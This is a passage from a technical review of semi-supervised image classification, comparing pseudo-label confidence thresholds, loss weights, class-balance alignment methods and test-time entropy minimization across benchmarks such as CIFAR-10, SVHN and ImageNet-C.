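| 2 | 31.30% / 8.16% | 14.80% / 7.28% | 14.62% / 7.40% | 23.40% / 8.64% |

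With 4,000 labels, fifteen of the sixteen settings are within two points of the best one, but only five are with 500 labels. A change in the weights that worsens the result by two points when labels are plentiful can worsen it by twenty-five when they are scarce.

In the top row, where the class-balance weight is 0.1, raising the entropy weight from 0.1 to 2 increases the error with 500 labels from 22.94% to 83.96%. A network that gave every image the same class would have an error of 90%, so this one had probably come close to collapse. Raising the class-balance weight to 2 brings the error back down to 23.40%. Too little entropy minimization also hurts. In the left-hand column, where the entropy term has very little weight, the error stays above 20% whatever the class-balance weight. This is consistent with the network stalling on vague predictions, which the entropy term is meant to prevent.

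The chosen weights, 0.8 for class balance and 0.4 for entropy, came from earlier work on noisy labels and were within a point of the best result in both halves of the table. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has to choose weights without a search. But these weights already suited this network and these images, and with 500 labels the results changed sharply as the weights varied, so the same values may not work well elsewhere.

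### Replacing the schedule with a filter

In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) kept the weight at 1 in most experiments and filtered the unlabelled examples instead. Their method, UDA, trains the network to match its own prediction on a lightly altered image when it sees a heavily altered copy. An example contributes to the unlabelled loss only if the top probability in the target prediction is above a threshold, which was 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.5 on ImageNet. UDA also sharpens the target by dividing the logits by 0.4, which raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales the results, so a prediction of (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.97, 0.03).

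Much of UDA's gain comes from altering images heavily with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotation or a change of contrast. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the same training had an error of 10.94% when the altered copies were only cropped and flipped, 5.43% with Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and 4.32% with RandAugment.

Xie and colleagues give an idealized account of why this should be so. Draw a line between two images whenever an alteration can turn one into the other, and assume that no alteration ever changes the true class. The images then fall into separate connected groups, and one labelled image is enough to label its whole group. If group $i$ holds a share $P_i$ of the images, the chance that $m$ random labels leave a new image without an answer is

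$$\sum_i P_i (1-P_i)^m .$$

With ten equal groups, one per class, 40 labels leave 0.9⁴⁰ = 1.5% of images in groups with no label. If the augmentations are so weak that each class splits into five groups, that share rises to 0.98⁴⁰ = 45%. Stronger augmentations merge groups, so a method needs fewer labels. This account assumes that a label spreads through its group without error, so it includes no wrong pseudo-labels and gives no guidance on the threshold.

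### FixMatch step by step

Sohn and colleagues simplified UDA into FixMatch, which became the usual starting point for later methods. "Augmentation" is the field's word for altering an image. On the small image datasets, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.
2. Apply weak augmentation to the labelled images, which means a random flip (except for house numbers) and a shift of up to 12.5%. Compute the average cross-entropy against the true labels.
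3. Apply weak augmentation to each unlabelled image and compute the network's prediction.
4. If the top probability is at least $\tau$ = 0.95, keep the top class as a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing in this step.
5. Apply strong augmentation to each image that passed: randomly chosen distortions, followed by Cutout. Compute the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the network's prediction on this copy.
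6. Add up these losses, divide by 448, multiply by $\lambda$ = 1, add the labelled loss and update the weights.

Training repeats this about a million times, and the final predictions come from a running average of the weights.

FixMatch has no schedule for $\lambda$, and Sohn and colleagues found that it did not need one. They suggest that the threshold may already provide a curriculum, because the network's top probability is usually below 0.95 early in training and more images pass as the network grows more confident. Step 6 always divides by 448, however many images pass, so the effective weight is $\lambda$ times the share that passes. That share is 0.05 if 22 images pass and 0.98 if 440 pass.

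Lee's weight follows a fixed schedule, whereas the threshold lets in the unlabelled loss according to the network's confidence. If the network is rightly unsure for a long time, the threshold delays the unlabelled loss for longer than a fixed schedule would. If the network becomes confident too soon, the loss comes in early and at full strength, and nothing in the method delays it.

Sohn and colleagues used the same settings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 at every number of labels, but changed them for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. With 10% of the ImageNet labels, they set $\tau$ to 0.7 and $\lambda$ to 10. With 1%, they set $\tau$ to 0.9 and $\lambda$ to 3, and added distribution alignment (covered in the next section) because FixMatch did not train well without it.

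### More pseudo-labels or better ones

A higher threshold leaves fewer pseudo-labels, and a larger share of them is correct. Sohn and colleagues measured both at the end of training on CIFAR-10, with one set of 250 labels. Converted to counts per 10,000 unlabelled images, their figures are:

| Threshold | Correct pseudo-labels | Wrong pseudo-labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9,361 | 639 | 6.40% |
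| 0.50 | 9,460 | 540 | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 9,448 | 534 | 5.09% |
| 0.85 | 9,502 | 429 | 5.12% |
| 0.90 | 9,539 | 382 | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 9,472 | 341 | 4.84% |
| 0.97 | 9,413 | 222 | 5.00% |
| 0.99 | 9,024 | 190 | 5.05% |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removes 151 wrong pseudo-labels but also 448 correct ones. The lowest threshold accepts every image but yields fewer correct pseudo-labels than 0.95, because training on all of them produces a worse network.

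Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The table supports this for thresholds of 0.5 and below, where the error is 1 to 1.6 points higher. It doesn't establish 0.95 as the best threshold, because the errors for all thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99 are within 0.3 points of one another, and FixMatch's results with 250 labels varied by about as much between different sets of labelled images. The figures are also from the end of training, when nearly every image passes. A threshold probably has most of its effect earlier, when few images pass and more of the predictions are wrong.

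A threshold of 0.25 is close to no threshold, since with ten classes the top probability can't be lower than 0.1. FixMatch still had an error of only 6.40% with it, compared with about 11% for MixMatch with the same number of labels. Most of FixMatch's advantage therefore comes from something other than the threshold, and tests of augmentation suggest that it comes from using weak augmentation for the pseudo-labels and strong augmentation for training. When Sohn and colleagues trained on weakly augmented copies instead, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, with the threshold still in place. When they used strong augmentation for the pseudo-labels too, training diverged early. With no augmentation for the pseudo-labels, the network overfitted them.

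The threshold also made sharpening unnecessary. MixMatch, which has no threshold, did far worse without sharpening. In FixMatch, Sohn and colleagues replaced the hard pseudo-labels with sharpened soft ones at several thresholds and found no significant difference. A prediction with confidence above 0.95 is already almost hard, so sharpening changes it little.

The error rate among pseudo-labels that pass the threshold depends on the task. If a network's confidence matches its accuracy, at most 5% of its predictions above 0.95 should be wrong. The table is consistent with this, with 341 of 9,813 wrong, or about 3.5%. But when Chen and colleagues ran FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, over 40% of the pseudo-labels were wrong by the end of training. A threshold limits errors only to the extent that confidence matches accuracy, and self-training can make the two diverge. Sohn and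 colleagues suggest better-calibrated confidence as a direction for future work.

### Thresholds that move

A single threshold treats all classes alike, though some are harder to learn. If the network rarely reaches 95% confidence on cats, few cats enter the unlabelled loss, and the network improves on them more slowly than on ships. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore lowers the threshold for classes that lag. The paper's ideal threshold for each class is 0.95 times the network's current accuracy on that class. Measuring this accuracy would require scarce labels, and doing so at every step would slow training, so *FlexMatch* uses a count instead.

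For each unlabelled image, FlexMatch records the class that the network last predicted with more than 95% confidence. Let $\sigma(c)$ be the number of images recorded for class $c$. Then

$$\beta(c) = \frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma(c')}, \qquad \tau(c) = \frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}\times 0.95 .$$

Suppose the count is 5,000 for ships, the largest class, and 2,000 for cats. Ships keep the full threshold of 0.95. For cats, $\beta$ is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24, which lets through almost every image that the network classifies as a cat.

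Early in training, these counts are unreliable, because the network's starting weights may lead it to assign most images to one class. While the images without a recorded class outnumber the largest class, FlexMatch divides by their number instead. If 1,000 of 50,000 images have a recorded class, no $\beta$ can exceed 1,000/49,000 = 0.02, and every threshold is at most 0.01. Zhang and colleagues call this a warm-up, in which the threshold rises from near zero. At the start, every unlabelled image therefore counts with its first pseudo-label, at the full weight of 1. FlexMatch loses both FixMatch's slow start and the protection that Lee's schedule was meant to give.

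The results with the fewest labels are good on three of four datasets:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.97% | 29.15% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |

With more labels, FlexMatch's gains over FixMatch are very small. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, FixMatch has an error of 4.21% and FlexMatch 4.19%. Zhang and colleagues also report that FlexMatch reached FixMatch's final accuracy in less than a fifth of the training time.

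A slow start isn't always necessary, even with four labels per class. Strong augmentation may be what makes the early pseudo-labels tolerable. When Zhang and colleagues gave plain pseudo-labelling the same moving thresholds, its error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels fell only from 74.61% to 73.74%.

SVHN is the exception. FlexMatch does worse than FixMatch there, and the gap grows with more labels. With 1,000 labels the error was 1.96% for FixMatch and 6.72% for FlexMatch. One likely cause is that FlexMatch judges how well it has learned a class by a count instead of by accuracy. Zhang and colleagues note that the count reflects learning only if the unlabelled classes are about equally common. In house numbers, low digits are more common than high ones, so FlexMatch would treat a rare digit as badly learned and accept doubtful predictions for it. It can also treat a class as well learned when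 many wrong images have been assigned to it, because those images raise the count.

FreeMatch (2022) and SoftMatch (2023) replace the fixed confidence threshold of 0.95. FreeMatch uses a running average of the network's confidence on unlabelled images as its overall threshold, then lowers it for classes that the network predicts less often. SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a gradual weighting. Images at or above the running average of confidence count in full, and the weight of the others falls along a bell-shaped curve. If the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.1, an image at 0.7 counts for 0.61 of a full example and one at 0.6 for 0.14. Both methods still infer how well the network is doing from its confidence, so if it becomes more confident in its mistakes, the threshold or average rises even though its predictions have not improved.

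### Who supplied the labels for tuning

Choosing a weight or threshold requires labelled data, which papers often leave out of the label count they advertise. Lee trained on as few as 100 labelled digits but used another 1,000 to choose some of his settings. Oliver and colleagues point out that many papers on SVHN train with 1,000 labels but tune on the full validation set of roughly 7,000. In practice, someone with 8,000 labelled images would use most of them for training.

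They stated that validation sets of a realistic size would not allow reliable comparison of methods, models and settings. If an experimenter with 500 labels sets aside 50 to choose among Arazo and colleagues' weights, an error near 13% has a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to reject the setting with an error of 84% but not to tell 12.88% from 17.62%. The errors differ even less across FixMatch's thresholds. Separating 4.84% from 6.40% takes about 1,700 labelled images for each measurement, nearly seven times the 250 that the network trained on.

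Cross-validation on a few labels can detect large failures, as in Grandvalet and Bengio's 2004 experiment, where it set the unlabelled weight $\lambda$ close to zero. A few labels are not enough for finer choices, which are usually made on another dataset with many labels.

Oliver and colleagues' comparison shows how hard this is to avoid. They tuned on the standard, large validation sets, then replaced the tuned values with a simpler set that all methods could share. The learning rate, the weight on the consistency loss and the method-specific settings still had to differ between methods.

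FixMatch uses the same settings for four datasets, which removes most of the need for tuning on a new one. But the experiments that justify its threshold of 0.95 used the test error on CIFAR-10, and other settings needed as much care as the threshold. In the same experiments, raising the optimizer's momentum from 0.9 to 0.999 gave an error of 84.33%. When labels were scarce, setting the weight decay (the penalty on large network weights) ten times too high or too low could raise the error by ten percentage points or more.

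With very few labels, results also depend on luck. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 CIFAR-10 labels, and the error ranged from 5.46% to 13.32%. Four random choices of one labelled image per class gave accuracies between 48.58% and 85.32%. When they chose the most typical images of each class, the median accuracy was 78%, and with the least typical ones the network learned nothing. These differences are larger than any difference in the table of thresholds.

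How a paper picks the final network also affects the error it reports. For FixMatch with 40 labels, Sohn and colleagues reported an error of 11.39% or 13.81%, depending on the augmentation, while Zhang and colleagues reported 7.47%. Zhang and colleagues used the lowest error that each run reached at any point, which can only be found with true labels. They argue that the usual median of the last 20 checkpoints penalizes methods that learn quickly and then overfit, and they add that FlexMatch still does better by the median. But the two papers' results for FixMatch differ by more than the 2.5 points that separate it from FlexMatch.

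### Unlabelled data from other classes

Researchers build the standard benchmarks by discarding labels from a labelled dataset, so the unlabelled images belong to the same classes as the labelled ones. Oliver and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which someone who wants to tell ten people's faces apart has a few photographs of each and adds a large collection of random faces. Almost none of these show the ten people, but the classifier must still assign each face to one of them. They found that the accuracy of semi-supervised methods can fall drastically when the unlabelled data have a different mix of classes from the labelled data.

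A threshold helps here only if the network is unsure about the strangers. Xie and colleagues went further by selecting images in advance. They trained a classifier on the labelled ImageNet images, ran it on a much larger collection, and kept the images it was most confident about for each class, 1.3 million in all. Training on these and the full labelled set raised accuracy from 78.43% to 79.05%. This selection also relies on the classifier's confidence, so a stranger who closely resembles one of the ten people would still get in.

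Unrelated images don't always do harm. Laine and Aila trained on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images and added 500,000 random images from the web, most of which belonged to none of the hundred classes. Temporal ensembling's error fell from 26.30% to 23.62%. Restricting the extra images to the right classes did no better, at 23.79%. Because the network had the true label for every CIFAR-100 training image, the extra images could smooth its predictions without overriding the labels. FixMatch also benefited from the unlabelled images in STL-10, some of which belong to other classes. With 1,000 labels, its error was 5.17% with the unlabelled images and 19.86% without them. The harm thus seems to depend on how many unrelated images there are and how many labels are available.

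### When the network is already trained

Most of these thresholds come from experiments with networks that start from random weights. Today a practitioner would usually start from a network pretrained on a large dataset, which leaves less room for unlabelled data to improve accuracy. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had an error of 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method they tested. The pretrained network also benefited from ImageNet's many labels. FixMatch later reached an error of about 4.3% with 4,000 labels and no pretraining, lower than both.

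Xie and colleagues tested the same question on text. They classified film reviews as positive or negative with 20 labelled reviews. UDA altered the unlabelled reviews by translating them into French and back. The starting points ranged from random weights to BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, in two sizes, and finally to a BERT that had also trained on unlabelled film reviews:

| Starting point | Error, labels only | Error with UDA |
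|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT, base size | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT, large size | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| Large BERT, also trained on film reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

UDA's gain shrinks from 18 points to about 2 as the starting network improves, although UDA still removes about a third of the remaining errors in the last row. On a harder task, rating reviews from one to five stars with 2,500 labels, UDA reduced the best starting network's error only from 32.39% to 32.08%.

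For images, the evidence is less favourable to a fixed threshold when the network is pretrained. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FixMatch reduced a pretrained network's accuracy on some classes to zero. A pretrained network is often confident from the first step, so many images can pass the threshold immediately, and the slow start that Sohn and colleagues counted on may not happen.

Confidence filtering remains in use all the same, for example in RegMixMatch (2025) with its two thresholds.

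## Does matching the expected class balance prevent collapse?

A collapsed model that confidently answers "cat" for every photograph satisfies both entropy minimization and consistency training. Preventing collapse therefore requires a constraint on the predictions as a group. Distribution alignment adds one by rescaling predictions so that their average matches an expected class balance. If that balance includes dogs, a model can't match it by always answering "cat", but it can still label the wrong photographs as dogs.

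### Confident on each input, spread over all of them

The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, looked for a way to improve a classifier with unlabelled data. They proposed that its predictions should carry as much information about the inputs as possible. The usual measure of this is the mutual information between input and predicted class. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for input $x$, and $\bar p_k$ is its average over all inputs, the mutual information is

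$$I = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{\bar p_k} = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(x))\big].$$

The second form comes from splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two logarithms. The last term is the average entropy, which entropy minimization lowers. The first is the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the model predicts every class equally often. Bridle and colleagues called the combination "firm but fair". For a set of photographs with as many cats as dogs, half of each taken indoors, it gives these values in nats:

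| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% cat for every photograph | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 50% cat for every photograph | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% cat for cats, 99% dog for dogs | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99% cat indoors, 99% dog outdoors | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The first two rows score zero, so the two terms together rule out both the collapsed model and the noncommittal one. But the last two rows score the same, although the model in the last row misclassifies half the photographs. Bridle and colleagues warned that any fully confident classification that cuts the data into parts of similar size maximizes the criterion. They drew 30 points from a single round cloud and trained a classifier with ten classes on them. It divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points, even though there were no groups to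 find. They recommended simple or well-regularized models, which can't draw contorted boundaries.

Suppose a model classifies photographs as cat or dog. Let $z$ be the log-odds of cat for one photograph, $p$ the corresponding probability, and $\bar z$ the log-odds of the average prediction. Entropy minimization alone pushes $z$ away from zero, toward the class the model already favors. Maximizing the mutual information changes $z$ in proportion to $(z-\bar z)\,p(1-p)$, which pushes it away from $\bar z$. If the average prediction is 70% cat, a prediction of 60% cat therefore moves toward dog.

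### The ReMixMatch procedure

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, added a version of this idea to MixMatch. They did not use the entropy of the average as a loss, because it favours equally common classes whether or not they are equally common, and because it would add another term to the objective. Instead they corrected the pseudo-labels:

1. Keep a running average $\tilde p$ of the predictions on unlabelled images over the last 128 batches.
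2. Estimate the target balance $t$ from the classes of the labelled images.
3. For each unlabelled image, multiply the predicted probability $q_k$ of each class by $t_k/\tilde p_k$, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one.
4. Sharpen the result and use it as the pseudo-label.

Suppose the prediction is (0.6, 0.4) for cat and dog, the running average is (0.7, 0.3) and the target is (0.5, 0.5). The products are 0.6 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.429 and 0.4 × 0.5/0.3 = 0.667. Dividing by their sum gives about (0.39, 0.61), so the label changes from cat to dog, and sharpening takes it to (0.29, 0.71). With an even target, the label is dog whenever the photograph's predicted probability of cat is below the average of 0.7, which is the same threshold as for mutual information.

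Alignment changes confident predictions little when the model's average prediction is moderate. With an even target and an average of 70% cat, a prediction of 99% cat becomes 97.7%. In a collapsed model, however, the average is extreme too. If the model gives 99% cat for every photograph, alignment turns every pseudo-label into (0.5, 0.5), which pulls the model out of the collapse without indicating which photographs show dogs. If the model gives one photograph 98% cat while the average is 99%, that photograph's pseudo-label becomes 67% dog. Alignment thus magnifies small differences between predictions, whether or not they have anything to do with dogs.

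Now suppose that 70% of the photographs really are cats, so the running average was right and the even target is wrong. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, 60% of the photographs with a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) show cats, and changing their label to dog raises the error rate among them from 40% to 60%. Alignment also changes the label, and raises the error rate, for the other photographs that the model predicts are between 50% and 70% likely to be cats. With the correct target of (0.7, 0.3), alignment would have left these predictions unchanged.

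A confidence threshold makes this worse. If alignment comes before a 95% threshold, a cat prediction needs an original probability of 97.8% to pass, while a dog prediction needs only 89.1%. Training then uses fewer reliable cat predictions and more doubtful dog predictions.

### What alignment adds

On one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Berthelot and colleagues measured an error of 5.94% for ReMixMatch with alignment and 7.28% without it. Other parts of the method mattered far more; for example, the error was 29.36% without weak augmentation for the pseudo-labels. In one training run, alignment also kept the average prediction much closer to the true class balance.

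With 40 labels, alignment was not enough to prevent collapse. Berthelot and colleagues found that they also had to train the network to tell whether an image is upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The training procedure rotates the images itself, so the correct answer does not depend on the network's predictions. They quadrupled the task's weight for 40 labels and got a median error of 15.08% over five sets of labels. At 250 labels, dropping the task raised the error by only 0.14 points.

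Alignment helps most when labels are scarce and classes are many. ReMixMatch beat FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, and Sohn and colleagues added ReMixMatch's components to FixMatch to find out why. Alignment mattered most, lowering FixMatch's error from 48.85–49.95%, depending on the augmentation, to 40.14%, below ReMixMatch's 44.28%. On CIFAR-10 the gain disappears as labels are added. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies of 86.1% for FixMatch and 89.7% for a version with alignment at 40 labels, but 94.9% for both at 250. The version with alignment was also pretrained on unlabelled images, so alignment may explain only part of the gain.

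The target was exactly right in these tests because the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are equally common and the experimenters labelled the same number of images from each. Someone who labelled 40 CIFAR-10 images at random would miss at least one class about 14% of the time. The estimated target for that class would be zero, and alignment would remove the class from every pseudo-label. A small mismatch seems to be tolerable, though. The digits in SVHN are not equally common, but four labels for each digit give an even target. With those labels, ReMixMatch had an error of 3.34%, against 3.96% or more for FixMatch.

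### Uneven pseudo-labels from even data

Pseudo-labels may be unevenly distributed across classes even when the classes themselves are equally common. Wang and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and found that its average predictions were highly uneven across classes, especially early in training. They attribute much of this to similarity between classes. For example, FixMatch often mistook ships for planes, which gives planes too many pseudo-labels and ships too few, and the model then trains on those imbalanced labels.

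Wang and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, which can classify an image by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a dog". On the balanced ImageNet dataset, CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number. Raising the confidence threshold could make the distribution even more uneven. When they used CLIP's confident predictions as the labels for FixMatch, accuracy fell from CLIP's own 59.6% to 55.7%. With their correction, it rose to 68.3%.

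The correction, called DebiasPL, subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of the running average $\hat p$ from the network's logits $f$:

$$\tilde f = f - \lambda \ln \hat p, \qquad \lambda = 0.5 .$$

This $\lambda$ is separate from the unlabelled weight. A second component changes the loss so that classes the network seldom predicts need a larger margin over the others. With 40 CIFAR-10 labels, the correction alone raised accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%, and adding the second component raised it to 94.6%.

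Wang and colleagues object that alignment works only if the true balance is known or the labelled and unlabelled data have the same balance, and they present DebiasPL as needing no such knowledge. Its formula contains no target, but subtracting $\ln \hat p$ from the logits is the same as dividing the probabilities by $\hat p$, which is alignment with an even target. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, DebiasPL applies this at half strength, so it also pushes predictions toward equal classes, only less strongly. In the example above, (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.495, 0.505), and the label still changes to dog.

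DebiasPL nevertheless did well on data with unequal class sizes. When the labelled data had 200 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest, DebiasPL raised FixMatch's accuracy from 62.3% to 71.4% with equally skewed unlabelled data, and from 72.1% to 83.5% with balanced unlabelled data.

### When classes are unequal

Researchers usually test such methods on a balanced test set, where accuracy equals the average recall across classes. Recall is the share of a class's images that the model classifies correctly. A model that predicts rare classes more often than they occur in its training data can score higher on this test while making more mistakes on the training data.

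*CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) tested FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class is 100 times as frequent as the rarest, in both the labelled and unlabelled sets. Recall was 98.5% for the most common class and 8.4% for the rarest. Precision, the share of a class's predictions that are right, was higher for the rarest class than for the most common one. The network seldom predicted the rarest class, but 97.7% of those predictions were right.

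CReST makes use of this. It trains a model, adds some of the pseudo-labelled images to the labelled set, and trains again. It keeps every image that the model assigns to the rarest class, but with the settings used for FixMatch only the most confident 22% of those assigned to the commonest. A second version, CReST+, adds alignment with a softened target, made by raising each class share to a power $t$ and rescaling. With $t$ = 0.5, a balance of (0.7, 0.3) becomes (0.60, 0.40). CReST+ starts with $t$ = 1, the unsoftened balance, and lowers it over successive rounds of training. With a tenth of the images labelled, the accuracies were:

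| Method | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 67.3% |
| With alignment to the labelled set's balance | 69.7% |
| With alignment to a softened target, $t$ = 0.5 | 73.6% |
| CReST | 74.8% |
| CReST+ | 78.1% |

Alignment to the correct class balance added 2.4 points, and a deliberately wrong, more even target added another 3.9, though the second gain depends on the test set being balanced. Balancing more strongly, with $t$ = 0.1 instead of 0.5, lowered accuracy because more pseudo-labels were wrong. When CReST favored rare classes too strongly, recall on the rarest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1% in the later rounds, but recall fell sharply on seven of the other nine classes and overall accuracy dropped by 3 points.

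The CReST experiments had over a thousand labels, and their labelled and unlabelled images were built to have the same class balance. In *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) used at most 250 labels and a version of MNIST in which half of the classes were much rarer than the rest. With 250 randomly chosen labels, FixMatch reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for training on the labels alone. The pseudo-labels that passed the threshold were spread less evenly across classes than on ordinary MNIST, and Gilhuber and colleagues conclude that these pseudo-labels kept confirming the imbalance.

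Their remedy was active learning, in which the experimenter chooses which images to label. The best rule for FixMatch picked images that lay far from those already labelled in the network's internal features. With 250 labels chosen this way, FixMatch reached 90.3% accuracy, against 70.2% with a rule that only tried to equalize the number of labels per class. New labels in unfamiliar regions can correct a group of wrong pseudo-labels, which a change in class totals can't do. With only 50 labels, though, picking the images about which the network was least certain did worse than labelling at random (38.3% against 51.2%).

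Two other versions of the dataset had problems that class totals don't capture. In one, most images were ambiguous digits, and FixMatch with 250 randomly chosen labels reached 71.3% accuracy, 11 points below training on the labels alone. Choosing the labels with the best active learning rule raised accuracy only to 78.2%. In the other, each class consisted mostly of near-copies of a few images, so a network could predict every class at the right rate and still miss the unusual examples. All these tests used one simple task and a small network.

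### Estimating an unknown balance

If the labelled and unlabelled sets have different class balances, a method can try to estimate the unlabelled balance from the model's predictions. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) does this in a separate first stage. It measures the error of an estimate by total variation distance, the share of images that would have to change class to turn the estimated balance into the true one. For example, an estimate of 50/50 when the true balance is 70/30 has a distance of 0.2. On CIFAR-10 with unequal classes, estimates based on a model trained only on the labelled images were off by 0.04 to 0.77, depending on the true balance and the estimator. The paper also suggests that a confidence threshold is unhelpful at this stage, because it discards the small probabilities that show how common the other classes are.

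Estimation becomes harder with few labels. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Estimation*, tested methods on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and three kinds of unlabelled data: balanced, skewed from common to rare in a fixed order, and skewed arbitrarily. FreeMatch, whose adaptive threshold appeared in the previous section, also has a term that favours equal classes. SimPro and CPG estimate the balance during training. SAGE is the method that Hou and colleagues propose. Averaged over their three settings for each kind of data, the accuracies were:

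| Method | Balanced | Skewed in order | Skewed arbitrarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 59.5% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| FreeMatch | 71.4% | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| SimPro | 16.3% | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| CPG | 63.2% | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| SAGE | 78.5% | 63.3% | 65.6% |

FreeMatch beat FixMatch by 12 points when the classes were equal in size. On skewed data, it was 0.4 points ahead when the skew followed a fixed order and about a point behind when the skew was arbitrary. This pattern is consistent with a balance assumption that is only sometimes true, but the two methods also use different thresholds, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the balance term. SimPro barely did better than guessing. It needs more labels, and on a larger dataset with a tenth of the images labelled, it reached 46.9%, against 50.4% for CPG and 53.8% for SAGE. All the accuracies in the table are low partly because Hou and colleagues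 used at most 14,000 unlabelled images and a quarter of FixMatch's usual training steps.

SAGE infers which images belong together from similarities among their internal features, without estimating the class balance. It confines the pseudo-labels to a second classifier head, much as Chen and colleagues did. In tests that added one component at a time, the second head and confidence weighting contributed 9.5 of the 12.3 points gained, and the similarity component contributed the rest. Hou and colleagues expect it to fail when a rare class has so few images that their neighbours come mostly from common classes.

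### Where the balance comes from

Each method relies on some belief about how common the classes are.

| Method | Belief about the unlabelled data | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Classes are about equally common | The formula |
| ReMixMatch | Same balance as the labelled data | Labelled images |
| CReST+ | Same balance as the labelled data, then evened out | Labelled images and a chosen power $t$ |
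| DebiasPL | None stated, but leans toward equal classes | The formula and the network's average prediction |
| SimPro, CPG | Can be inferred during training | The network's predictions, starting from the labels |

They also need the list of classes, and they assume that every unlabelled image belongs to one of them.

Berthelot and colleagues note that the class balance could come from outside knowledge instead of being estimated from labels. A hospital might take disease rates from its records, if the unlabelled scans come from the same mix of patients. If it relies on labelled scans instead, they have to be a random sample. With 40 random labels, the estimated share of a disease that affects 30% of patients has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and a disease that affects 1% would be missing from the sample about two times out of three. Doctors who deliberately label equal numbers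 of each disease get more examples of the rare ones, but their labels can't be used to estimate how common each disease is.

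## What happens when entropy is minimized with no labels at all?

Semi-supervised training uses a few labelled examples at every step, and these can correct wrong pseudo-labels. Test-time adaptation instead updates an already trained classifier using only unlabelled data as they arrive, usually because those data look different from the training set, as when fog covers a camera. Many of these methods minimize entropy, so they show what entropy minimization does when labels were used only to train the initial network. A later section covers test-time reinforcement learning, a related approach for language models.

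### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed a method for people who have a trained network but not its training data, perhaps for reasons of privacy or bandwidth. It changes only the normalization layers. Such a layer standardizes each internal signal $x$ of the network with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

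$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

For each batch of test images, Tent does the following:

1. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch, in place of the values saved from training.
2. It predicts a class for each image.
3. It takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of those predictions. The step affects only later batches.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the network never performed better than it did without adaptation.

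"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" uses entropy because confident predictions on corrupted images were more often correct. The paper acknowledges that minimizing entropy on one image has a trivial solution, which puts all the probability on the top class, and it relies on batches with shared parameters to prevent this. However, a network that confidently predicts the same class for every image also has almost no entropy on a batch, so batching makes the trivial solution harder to reach but does not rule it out.

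The main test was ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. Tent had an error of 44.0%. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ without the entropy step gave 49.9%. Among networks trained specifically to resist corruption, one trained on adversarial noise had 50.2%, and one whose training also included images in altered styles had 47.4%. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at the highest severity, the errors were:

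| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels above a tuned threshold | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

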